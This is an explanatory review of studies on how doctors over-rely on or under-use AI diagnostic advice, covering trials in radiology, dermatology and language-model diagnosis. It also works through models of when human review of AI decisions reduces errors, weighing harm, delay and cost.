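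Two smaller studies had readers examine the same images with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans. The AI marked an aneurysm on some scans that had none. Each experience group gave 30 ratings of these scans without AI and 30 with it. Inexperienced readers rated the scans unremarkable 19 times without AI and only seven times with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The study is too small to show that experts are unaffected by the AI's errors.

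The other study was about errors of omission. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms while a device tracked their eyes. Sánchez reports that the readers' median sensitivity for cancers the AI had failed to mark was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so this drop, too, is a poor guide to how many cancers readers would miss in practice.

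Language models can mislead doctors in a similar way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The recommendations were unaltered for half the physicians. For the other half, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

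Three doctors scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. Physicians who were offered sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those offered flawed advice averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT.

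The average understates the harm on the flawed cases, because the other three recommendations were sound. If both groups did equally well on the sound cases, a 14-point overall difference means a loss of about 28 points on the flawed ones. If the 30% who did not consult ChatGPT lost nothing, those who did lost about 40 points. But the trial had no group without AI, so this loss includes the help that the other group got from sound advice.

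Doctors may be misled by people just as easily as by AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

### Doctors who ignore right advice

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite problem among 223 dermatologists, most of them recruited through a German professional association. Each dermatologist rated 24 pictures of skin lesions on a slider from benign to malignant, saw the AI's rating, and could then move the slider. The researchers made the AI wrong on five of the 24 pictures and told the dermatologists it was about 80% accurate.

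The dermatologists were right in 63.9% of cases before they saw the AI's advice and 64.9% afterwards. If they had always accepted the advice, they would have been right in 79%. The table shows what they did when only their first answer or only the AI's advice was right.

| Who was right at first | Cases | Ended with the right answer | Ended with the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI | 1,384 | 139 | 1,245 |
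| Only the dermatologist | 569 | 487 | 82 |

When the AI disagreed with the dermatologists, it was right 71% of the time, but they changed their answer only 11% of the time. Their relative AI reliance was 0.10 and their relative self-reliance was 0.86.

The two measures add up to 0.96. A total below 1 suggests that the dermatologists could not tell good advice from bad, since they gave way to wrong advice slightly more often (14%) than to right advice (10%). The scoring may explain some of this, because any rating from 41 to 60 counted as wrong. A dermatologist who moved from 65 to 55 after wrong advice counted as misled even though she had not adopted the AI's answer. By weight of advice, which counts partial moves, the dermatologists moved slightly further towards right advice than wrong advice.

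Their caution may have been reasonable given what they knew. A dermatologist who believes she is right about 90% of such pictures has little reason to defer to an AI that is right about 80%. The participants got no feedback during the task, so they could not discover that they were right only 64% of the time.

Cabitza and colleagues found a similar pattern across six kinds of diagnosis, including knee scans, heart tracings and endoscopy. AI advice raised average accuracy by two percentage points. Doctors failed to use good advice more often than they accepted bad advice, and the first error reduced their accuracy more. Cabitza and colleagues also measured appropriate reliance at well below 50%, but their measure is based on confidence and can be low even when decisions are good.

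A trial of GPT-4 may be another example of under-reliance. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose difficult written cases using their usual reference sources, with or without GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians may have dismissed right answers that contradicted their first impression, or may have received worse answers than the researchers did because they wrote poor prompts, or both. The trial did not measure which happened.

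### Why the experiments disagree

The timing of the advice probably explains part of the contrast. The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw a suggestion with each image, and the Pakistani physicians could read ChatGPT's recommendation before forming a view. In the studies by Küper and Cabitza and their colleagues, doctors gave their own answers first, which may have made them reluctant to change them. The advice also took different forms, and a page of fluent medical reasoning gives a doctor reasons to change her mind that a number on a slider does not.

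The two kinds of error can also appear in one experiment. The dermatologists' accuracy fell by seven percentage points on the pictures with wrong advice and rose by three on those with right advice. Right advice was nearly four times as common, so the net effect was a small gain. A researcher who looked only at the pictures with wrong advice would have concluded that the AI was harmful.

Trust and experience also affected both over-reliance and under-reliance among the dermatologists. Those who trusted the system more adopted more of its right answers and were more easily misled by its wrong ones. The opposite was true of more experienced dermatologists. Experience may therefore make doctors less willing to take any advice, as well as better at spotting errors. This reluctance could partly explain why the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study resisted wrong suggestions better than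 their colleagues. To find out, researchers would have to check how often the same radiologists also resisted suggestions that would have corrected them.

### What planted errors and written cases can show

Planted errors show how likely a doctor is to accept wrong advice, but the harm in practice also depends on how often the advice is wrong. In the Pakistani trial, the advice was wrong in half the cases, and the average loss was 14 points. If doctors responded the same way to a system that was wrong in 5% of cases, the average loss would be 1.4 points, and at 1% it would be about 0.3.

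Doctors who see wrong AI advice every few cases may stay more alert than doctors who have just seen 200 right answers. A test with many AI errors can therefore overstate the total harm but understate how easily each rare error would get past a doctor in daily work.

Planted errors may also be unlike real ones. Küper and colleagues randomly chose which pictures the AI would get wrong, regardless of difficulty. A real system probably fails more often on ambiguous pictures, where a dermatologist is also unsure and less able to correct it. Studies that use the AI's own mistakes avoid this problem.

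How common cancer is among the patients also matters. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied radiologists reading a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer. Ordinary Swedish screening finds about five cancers per 1,000 women. A radiologist who expects cancer in half the mammograms may look harder and believe a false alarm more readily than one who expects it in one in 200.

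Written cases leave out much of what might catch an error in practice. A doctor at work can examine the patient again, order a test, ask a colleague or wait a day. But she may have less time for each patient. The Pakistani physicians had more than 12 minutes for each case, whereas an ordinary specialist consultation in a trial in China lasted 4.4 minutes.

### Evidence from live care

Trials with real patients measure the combined effect of right and wrong AI advice, each occurring as often as it does in practice. The largest is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to mammography screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. If they had often overlooked cancers because the AI missed them, more cancers should have surfaced between screening rounds.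 The rate of such cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, and the confidence interval for the difference ranged from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Over-reliance may still have delayed diagnosis for some women, but the overall result does not suggest that this harm outweighed the benefit.

Sánchez suggests that doctors may do better with AI whose output they can check quickly. A radiologist can look at a marked spot on a mammogram in seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis in a complicated case takes much the same reasoning as making one. This would explain why AI improved cancer detection in the MASAI trial while GPT-4 barely helped physicians with difficult cases, though nobody has yet tested the explanation directly.

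*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in two hospitals in western China that looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot. The trial randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use the chatbot on their own before seeing a specialist, to use it with help from staff, or to see a specialist without using it. The chatbot asked patients about their symptoms and wrote a report with possible diagnoses and tests. The 111 specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report before the consultation. They then spent 3.1 minutes with patients who had used the chatbot on their own, compared with 4.4 minutes with those who had not used it.

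To check whether specialists were copying from the chatbot, Tao and colleagues trained a program to predict from a specialist's notes whether the patient had used it. If specialists had been pasting in the chatbot's text or systematically adopting its conclusions, their notes on patients who had used it should have differed from their notes on those who hadn't. The program did no better than chance, and specialists recorded similar numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments for both groups.

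Tao and colleagues overstate this result when they call it "compelling evidence" that specialists did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. They had displayed the report on the patient's phone to prevent copying, so the result may not apply to software that puts a draft into the medical record. The chatbot's diagnoses agreed with 67% of the specialists' notes and conflicted with fewer than 6%, and the rest had no diagnosis to compare. Where they agreed, the specialist may have reached the diagnosis independently or got the idea from the report. Of the 72 specialists who found the chatbot useful for their decisions, 63 valued its diagnostic suggestions, so at least some were probably taking them into account.

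The method would also miss occasional serious errors. Suppose the chatbot was wrong about one patient in 20 and the specialists adopted every error. Nineteen notes in 20 would be unaffected, so the program would probably detect nothing. A more direct test would be to establish the right diagnosis independently, pick out the visits where the chatbot's report was wrong, and check what the specialist decided.

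### Training and practice

Attempts to correct over-reliance and under-reliance have had mixed results. Among the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven reported interventions or conditions that improved appropriate reliance, five reported ones that worsened it, and six found no clear effect. Nearly all of these studies tested novices, so the trials with doctors deserve more weight.

Training is meant to teach doctors what an AI's mistakes look like and how to check for them. In the Pakistani trial, physicians who had taken a 20-hour course were still misled by wrong advice. Sánchez points out that the trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 25. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same limitation, because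 all 60 participants had received AI training.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that language models help doctors more when they come with training. Comparing separate trials gives only weak evidence for this, because the doctors and cases differ. A better experiment would randomly assign doctors to training or no training, then give both groups a mix of sound and flawed AI advice. The mix matters because training that dwells on failures could simply teach doctors to distrust the AI. Raees and Papangelis list a poor first impression of an AI among the factors that worsened reliance.

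Practice with feedback is meant to give doctors the answers they often don't get in clinical work. A doctor judges a case, sees the AI's advice, makes a final decision and immediately learns who was right. Over many cases she can learn where the system tends to fail and how good her own judgement is, which Küper's dermatologists had no chance to do. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's limitations and then used a teaching application with a built-in chatbot. A pilot like this can show that the teaching is feasible, but it would take a longer, controlled study to find out whether it changes how the students handle wrong advice once they are doctors.

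Practice cases are hard to choose. If a system is right 95% of the time, 20 randomly chosen cases contain one error on average and have a 36% chance of containing none. Doctors could finish the session trusting the system more without having learned anything about its errors. A set in which half the advice is wrong gives them more errors to learn from but may leave them too suspicious. Trainers can reduce this risk by telling doctors the real error rate and finishing with a run of ordinary cases.

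### Explanations

Explanations are meant to let doctors check the reasoning behind a recommendation and reject the recommendation if the reasoning is flawed. In Raees and Papangelis's review, the two most common kinds, which show similar past cases or highlight the parts of the input that most influenced the answer, had no effect on appropriate reliance. Sánchez gives a possible reason. Many explanations are approximations that a separate method computes after the AI has answered, and different methods can contradict each other about the same prediction. A doctor who checks such an explanation may not be checking how the AI reached its answer.

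Explanations from language models have had more varied results. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 published cases. One group had no AI. The other three each saw GPT-4's output in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The other two formats brought gains of 5.0 and 2.5 points, both of which could be due to chance.

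Spitzer and colleagues think that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's errors, but their figures only weakly support this. Radiologists adopted a wrong diagnosis in about 30% of cases when they saw the reasoning, and in 25% to 31% when they saw little or no explanation. The model was more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80%, compared with 75%), so those radiologists received better advice. In cases where the model's correctness was the same in every format, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage. However, that comparison left out many of the cases where AI help mattered most, and another analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured step-by-step reasoning. The benefit may be real, but the study does not establish that it came from radiologists detecting more errors.

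The list of five diagnoses seems to have misled radiologists. When its first diagnosis was wrong, they adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases. This is surprising because doctors often use such lists to avoid settling on an answer too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth possibility. However, the list's first diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, while the step-by-step answer was wrong in four, so some of the difference may come from the cases.

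### Displayed uncertainty and traffic lights

Showing doctors a system's uncertainty is meant to draw their attention to the answers most likely to be wrong. This can work only if the system is less certain when it is wrong, but language models often give wrong answers with high confidence. Raees and Papangelis list showing uncertainty among the remedies that had no effect.

The way a model's uncertainty is displayed also affects how much people agree with it. Villavicencio and colleagues gave members of the public eight medical questions, half of which the language model had answered wrongly. Highlighting individual words with high uncertainty made people agree with the model more, possibly because the other words looked reliable. A single uncertainty score for the whole answer did not increase agreement, but it lowered people's confidence in their own answers. None of the displays reliably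 improved accuracy.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a trial of 72 physicians trained in AI. They received six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set their general expectations, and a rating of each recommendation as a number and a coloured traffic light. The ratings came from averaging the output of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the benchmark accuracy and ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9).

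This is the most direct evidence that a simple display can improve doctors' decisions when some of the AI's advice is wrong. The physicians received both cues together, so the trial cannot show which one helped. The result is also an average over all six cases, so it does not show whether the physicians rejected more flawed advice, accepted more sound advice, or both.

The traffic light may work less well outside the experiment. The researchers planted errors in good answers, and three other models may easily detect such errors. They are less likely to detect a mistake they would have made themselves. If all the models learned the same outdated treatment from the same textbooks, the light would be green for an answer recommending it. A hospital could test this by collecting the system's real errors and counting how many the light would have marked red or amber.

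### Deciding first and getting a second opinion

Asking doctors to decide before they see the AI's advice is meant to give them their own judgment to compare it with. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a case before they can accept an answer. Raees and Papangelis found that cognitive forcing improved appropriate reliance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes DEFT-AI, a teaching method in which trainees state their reasoning before looking at the AI's recommendation. The supervisor can then also see what the trainee would have decided alone.

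But doctors who decide first may cling to their initial answer. The dermatologists and the doctors in Cabitza's study all decided first, and both groups made too little use of good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but made little difference afterwards. Deciding first is therefore a sensible precaution where doctors are at least as accurate as the AI, or where accepting a wrong recommendation would be especially dangerous. Where the AI is much more accurate, deciding first could cause more wrong diagnoses than it prevents.

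Raees and Papangelis also count second opinions among the remedies that helped. A second opinion is meant to expose errors through disagreement, so its value depends on whether the two sources make different mistakes. Suppose two systems each answer 5% of yes/no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.25% of questions, and the second system will disagree with the first on 95% of the first one's errors. If the second system shares half of the first one's errors, both will be wrong on 2.5% of questions, ten times as many. In those cases, the doctor would see the two systems agree and become more confident in the wrong answer.

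Asking a colleague avoids some of the errors that models share, but only if the colleague judges the case independently. If the colleague has seen the AI's recommendation, the same wrong advice may have misled both doctors, and the colleague's agreement would then be little evidence that the advice is right. The first doctor might still accept it readily, since physicians follow wrong advice from a human expert about as much as from an AI.

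### How a remedy can trade one error for the other

A remedy can change how willing doctors are to follow advice, how well they tell good advice from bad, or both. A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every recommendation, so it can reduce over-reliance only by making doctors more reluctant to accept any recommendation. A display that correctly marks which recommendations are doubtful can reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance.

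The table shows how two hypothetical remedies would affect Dr Reed from the earlier example, who follows 70% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice when she and the AI disagree. The warning makes her less willing to follow advice but doesn't change her ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′). Where the AI is better, the 100 cases are the same as before. Only the AI is right at first in 20 of them, and only Dr Reed is in 10. Where the doctor is better, the two numbers are swapped.

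| Remedy | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Accuracy where the AI is better | Accuracy where the doctor is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| General warning | 51% | 23% | 77.9% | 80.5% |
| Display that marks doubtful answers | 75% | 25% | 82.5% | 82.5% |

The warning lowers the doctor's overall accuracy where the AI is better than she is, because she now rejects too much good advice. In a study that tested only wrong advice, the warning and the display would appear to work about equally well, since both sharply reduce the share of wrong advice she follows. A hospital might still accept the lower accuracy if the errors the warning prevents are much more serious than those it causes.

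To detect such a trade-off, researchers need to randomly assign doctors to work with or without the remedy, give both groups a mix of sound and flawed AI advice, and compare them on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. A third group without any AI would show whether doctors who use the AI with the remedy do better than doctors working alone. Repeating the test after a few months would show whether staff still notice a traffic light once they are used to it.

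Most trials of remedies have been too small to measure their effects on both over-reliance and under-reliance. If Qazi's trial had 36 physicians in each group, each group gave 108 answers to flawed cases, well short of the 174 independent informative cases needed to detect a 15-point difference in how often doctors followed wrong advice. A trial would need about the same number of additional cases to test how often doctors follow right advice.

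Before choosing a remedy, a department should find out whether over-reliance or under-reliance does more harm. In Küper's study, wrong advice led dermatologists to abandon 82 right answers, while right advice led them to correct 139 wrong ones. A warning strong enough to stop them changing any answers would have prevented the 82 errors but also the 139 corrections. Far more often, in 1,245 cases, they kept a wrong answer when the AI was right. Seeing their own accuracy next to the AI's would probably have helped them more than a warning.

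## Deciding whether a human should review the AI's decisions

Requiring a doctor to approve an AI's decisions can leave patients worse off than letting the AI decide alone, if the doctor accepts wrong advice and rejects right advice. For any task, a hospital can let a doctor decide alone, let the AI decide alone, have a doctor review the AI's decisions, or divide the cases between them. To choose well, it needs to know how often doctors and the AI each make mistakes, and how doctors change the AI's decisions when they review them.

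### When review reduces errors

Suppose an AI gets a share e of yes/no decisions wrong. A reviewer corrects a share c of those errors, but also spoils a share f of the AI's right decisions by overruling them. After review, the remaining errors are those the reviewer missed and those the reviewer introduced:

error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

| AI's error rate (e) | Errors corrected (c) | Right decisions spoiled (f) | Error rate after review |
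|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 3% | 5.85% |
| 5% | 40% | 1% | 3.95% |
| 1% | 40% | 1% | 1.59% |

Over 10,000 decisions, the reviewer in the first row corrects 200 errors and introduces 285. The reviewer in the second row also corrects 200 but introduces only 95. The third row has the same reviewer as the second, but the AI makes only 100 errors, so the reviewer corrects 40 and introduces 99.

Review lowers the error rate when ec is greater than (1 − e)f, or equivalently when e is greater than f ÷ (c + f). Here e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of its wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of its right decisions that the reviewer overrules. If c is 40% and f is 1%, the AI must be wrong in more than 2.4% of cases for review to help. The more accurate the AI is, the less often the reviewer can overrule right decisions before review raises the error rate.

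A two-stage test of staff gives both numbers, since c is 100% minus the over-reliance rate and f is the under-reliance rate. Dr Reed, from the earlier example, had an over-reliance rate of 70% and an under-reliance rate of 7.5%, so her c is 30% and her f is 7.5%. With those rates, her review helps only if the AI is wrong in more than 20% of cases. The AI in that example was wrong in exactly 20%, so she scored the same as Dr Cole, who approved everything.

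It is easy to overlook spoiled decisions, where the reviewer rejects right advice from the AI. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) simulates errors as the nurse's reliance multiplied by the AI's error rate. This corresponds to e(1 − c) alone, so a reviewer can never do harm in the model. Tajima estimates that an AI must be at least 89% accurate to keep errors below 10% when inexperienced nurses use it for complex tasks. The required accuracy would be higher if the nurses also rejected some right advice.

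### Weighing harm, delay and cost

Errors differ in how much they matter, so a hospital should weight them. Let h₁ be the average harm of an error that review corrects, h₂ the average harm of an error it introduces, and k the cost of reviewing one case, including any harm from delay. Review is worthwhile if:

e × c × h₁ > (1 − e) × f × h₂ + k

In the third row of the table, review introduces about two and a half times as many errors as it corrects. It could still prevent more harm than it causes if the errors it corrects were missed cancers and those it introduces were unnecessary second scans. If the reviewer instead cancelled urgent referrals that the AI had rightly made, review would be even worse than the error rates suggest.

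At two minutes a case, reviewing those 10,000 decisions would take about 333 hours, or more than eight hours for each error corrected. A hospital with a long waiting list might prevent more harm by spending that time on patients. Review can also delay treatment. An overnight wait for approval matters little for a routine repeat prescription but could seriously harm a patient with a suspected stroke.

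Working with AI doesn't reliably save doctors time either. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which GPT-4 raised 92 physicians' scores on treatment decisions by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled three studies and found no overall difference in time, though their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a few minutes saved or lost.

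### Why reviewers may catch less when errors are rare

A reviewer's c may fall as the AI improves, because people look less hard for things they seldom find. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues compared how radiologists judged the same 758 mammograms in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and in a study where half the women had it. In screening, radiologists caught 61% of the cancers and correctly cleared 98% of the healthy women. In the study, they caught 81% and cleared 67%. The radiologists were looking for cancers rather than for an AI's mistakes, and the decisions made in the study did not affect real patients. But if reviewers of AI behave the same way, both c and f will fall when errors become rare, and the reviewer will come closer to approving everything.

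People also defer more to a system they believe is accurate. Tajima cites experiments in which members of the public used a model to predict the results of speed dates. They agreed with it about 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate, and 82% of the time when told it was 95% accurate. This is sensible, but it may mean that reviewers catch fewer of the errors an accurate system still makes.

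Reviewers may lose skill as well. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopies done without AI, in which the share where doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. A before-and-after study can't rule out other causes, but a reviewer who no longer practises a task will probably get worse at checking it. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, warns that human review relies on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they sometimes don't do.

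A hospital can get a realistic estimate of c by occasionally adding a decision with a known error to the ordinary review queue without telling the reviewers, with a safeguard that stops the error from reaching a patient.

### How humans and AI perform together

In most early experiments, the human made the final decision. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Humans with AI did better than humans alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations) but worse than either the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

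Vaccaro and colleagues found that when humans were more accurate than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, adding a human made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). They illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments. In sorting bird pictures, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

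Most of these experiments predate current language models, and they gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) found that only ten of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback on the right answers. When participants got both AI explanations and this feedback, the human and AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone (g = 0.30), although the margin of error included zero. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). No study had assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the experiments may explain the pattern. Many doctors get little feedback in practice, so the less favourable result may be closer to hospital conditions.

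More recent trials have used much stronger models, and doctors with AI still often do worse than the AI alone. In the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 outscored the physicians who could consult it. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 clinicians, most of them kidney specialists, on difficult written cases. Clinicians without AI listed the right diagnosis in their top three in 37.2% of cases. Those who saw GPT-5's suggestions after giving their own answers reached 57.5%, and GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%.

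In the trial by Bentegeac and colleagues, the clinician was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right in 178 cases, and clinicians corrected their answer in 85 of them. Only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The AI group's first answers were right in 25.4% of cases, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI, perhaps because clinicians who expected help put less effort into their first attempt. Bentegeac and colleagues cite another trial with a smaller gap, in which doctors scored 75% without AI and 82% or 85% with it, depending on how they used it, while the AI alone scored 90%.

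Treatment plans show a similar gap. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) used 100 cases based on real requests from general doctors for specialist advice. In the current version of the study, 101 US physicians each wrote plans for six cases, sometimes with help from GPT-5.4. Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm, and more harmful errors counted more in the score. Physicians scored higher with AI than without it, but still below leading models working alone.

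Wu and colleagues calculate that if the physicians had added every recommendation GPT-5.4 gave them to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the model. So the physicians and the model made partly different mistakes, and the physicians lost much of the benefit of the model's help by leaving out good advice. More than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order an important test, which a reviewer who only strikes bad items from an AI's list won't notice.

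However, a human working with a model can sometimes be more accurate than the model alone, even when the human is a novice. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial in which students with a language model diagnosed more accurately than either unaided students or the model alone.

In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors went further, arguing in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, doctors who try to correct its errors will probably make care worse. The four expect AI to be ready to work alone on some clinical tasks by 2030, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). The article also notes that co-author Neal Khosla runs Curai Health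 and that co-author Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. Some comparisons also gave the AI an advantage. In one, a Microsoft system competed against physicians who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji replies that medicine's long experience of trying to improve quality is a reason for caution. The trials do support the narrower claim that doctors with the final say often waste good advice from a better system. They provide much less evidence about reviewers who intervene only when they have strong grounds to suspect an error, or who see only the doubtful cases.

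### Dividing the work in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a division of labour with real patients. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, software instead gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth at each score (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*).

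| Risk score | Radiologists who read it | AI's marks on suspicious areas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | None |
| 8 and 9 | One | Available after a first look without them |
| 10 | Two | Available after a first look without them |

Radiologists had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Every examination was read by at least one radiologist, so the trial did not test AI working alone.

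In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report that radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings with AI (61,248, compared with 109,692 without it). Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, with almost the same rate of false alarms. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and a specificity of 98.5% in both groups.

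Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from finding more cancers at screening, some of which might never have caused harm. The trial counted a cancer as missed if it appeared after a clear screening result and before the next round or within two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 of these interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Screening with AI found 338 cancers, so its sensitivity was 338 ÷ (338 + 82), or 80.5%. If there had been 93 interval cancers with AI too, it would have been 78.4%. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of harmless cancers.

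The firmer finding is that radiologists did far less reading without a clear increase in missed cancers. The trial was designed to rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers, and the upper end of its margin of error was an 18% rise. The trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from sorting the examinations and how much from marking suspicious areas, because the software did both. AJMC quotes Gommers as saying the results could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads, and several Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method.

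### Matching the workflow to accuracy and overlap

A hospital can choose a workflow by comparing how accurate the professional and the AI are and how far their errors overlap.

*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* shows that an AI and radiologists can find almost the same number of cancers while each missing some that the other finds. Researchers ran an AI on 249,402 Danish screening examinations and set its threshold so that its sensitivity matched that of the first radiologists to read them. The AI flagged 1,292 cancers and the first radiologists flagged 1,291. But the AI flagged 86 fewer of the cancers that screening had detected, and more of the interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings), 126 compared with the radiologists' 39. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the first radiologists'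 own readings helped to determine which cancers screening detected.

The AI and the human reviewer should judge each case independently, so that each can catch errors the other makes. Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of yes/no cases and a radiologist in 10%, and neither sees the other's answer. When they disagree, a second radiologist, also wrong in 10% of cases, decides. If all their errors are independent, the first two disagree in 14% of cases and are both wrong in 0.5%. The final error rate is 0.5% plus a tenth of 14%, or 1.9%, much lower than the AI's 5%. But if the first radiologist makes every error the AI makes and is also wrong in another 5% of cases, the final error rate is 5.5%, and the hospital would do better to use the AI alone.

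The second opinion can also come from another AI, which will have its own c and f. Wu and colleagues found that combining models from different companies worked better than having models from one company check themselves, but only when a strong model made the final revision. Some combinations did worse than the best model alone.

Another approach is to send people only some cases. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes a proposal for radiology in which AI handles some cases entirely, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest. Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind the proposal, told RSNA that radiologists are now "afraid to trust AI fully, but too reliant to ignore it".

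Reviewing only the cases the AI marks as doubtful can reduce errors even when reviewing every case increases them. In the earlier example, the AI was wrong in 5% of cases, and the reviewer corrected 40% of its errors but made 3% of its right decisions wrong. Reviewing every case raised the error rate to 5.85%. Now suppose the AI marks a tenth of its cases as doubtful, and is wrong in 23% of those and 3% of the rest. If the reviewer sees only the doubtful cases, the error rate falls from 5% to 4.3%, for a tenth of the work. With this reviewer, review helps only for groups of cases in which the AI is wrong more than 7% of the time. The gain will be smaller if doubtful cases are also harder for the reviewer.

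### Reasons to keep a reviewer anyway

A hospital may have good reason to keep a reviewer who doesn't improve average accuracy, such as preventing rare catastrophes. In the third row of the table, the reviewer corrected 40 errors and introduced 99. If one of the 40 would have killed a patient, and each of the 99 led to a repeat visit, most people would keep the reviewer. A hospital that makes this argument needs evidence that reviewers catch the catastrophic errors, which it can test with simulated cases. For some dangers, such as a tenfold overdose, a fixed limit in the prescribing software may be more dependable than a tired doctor.

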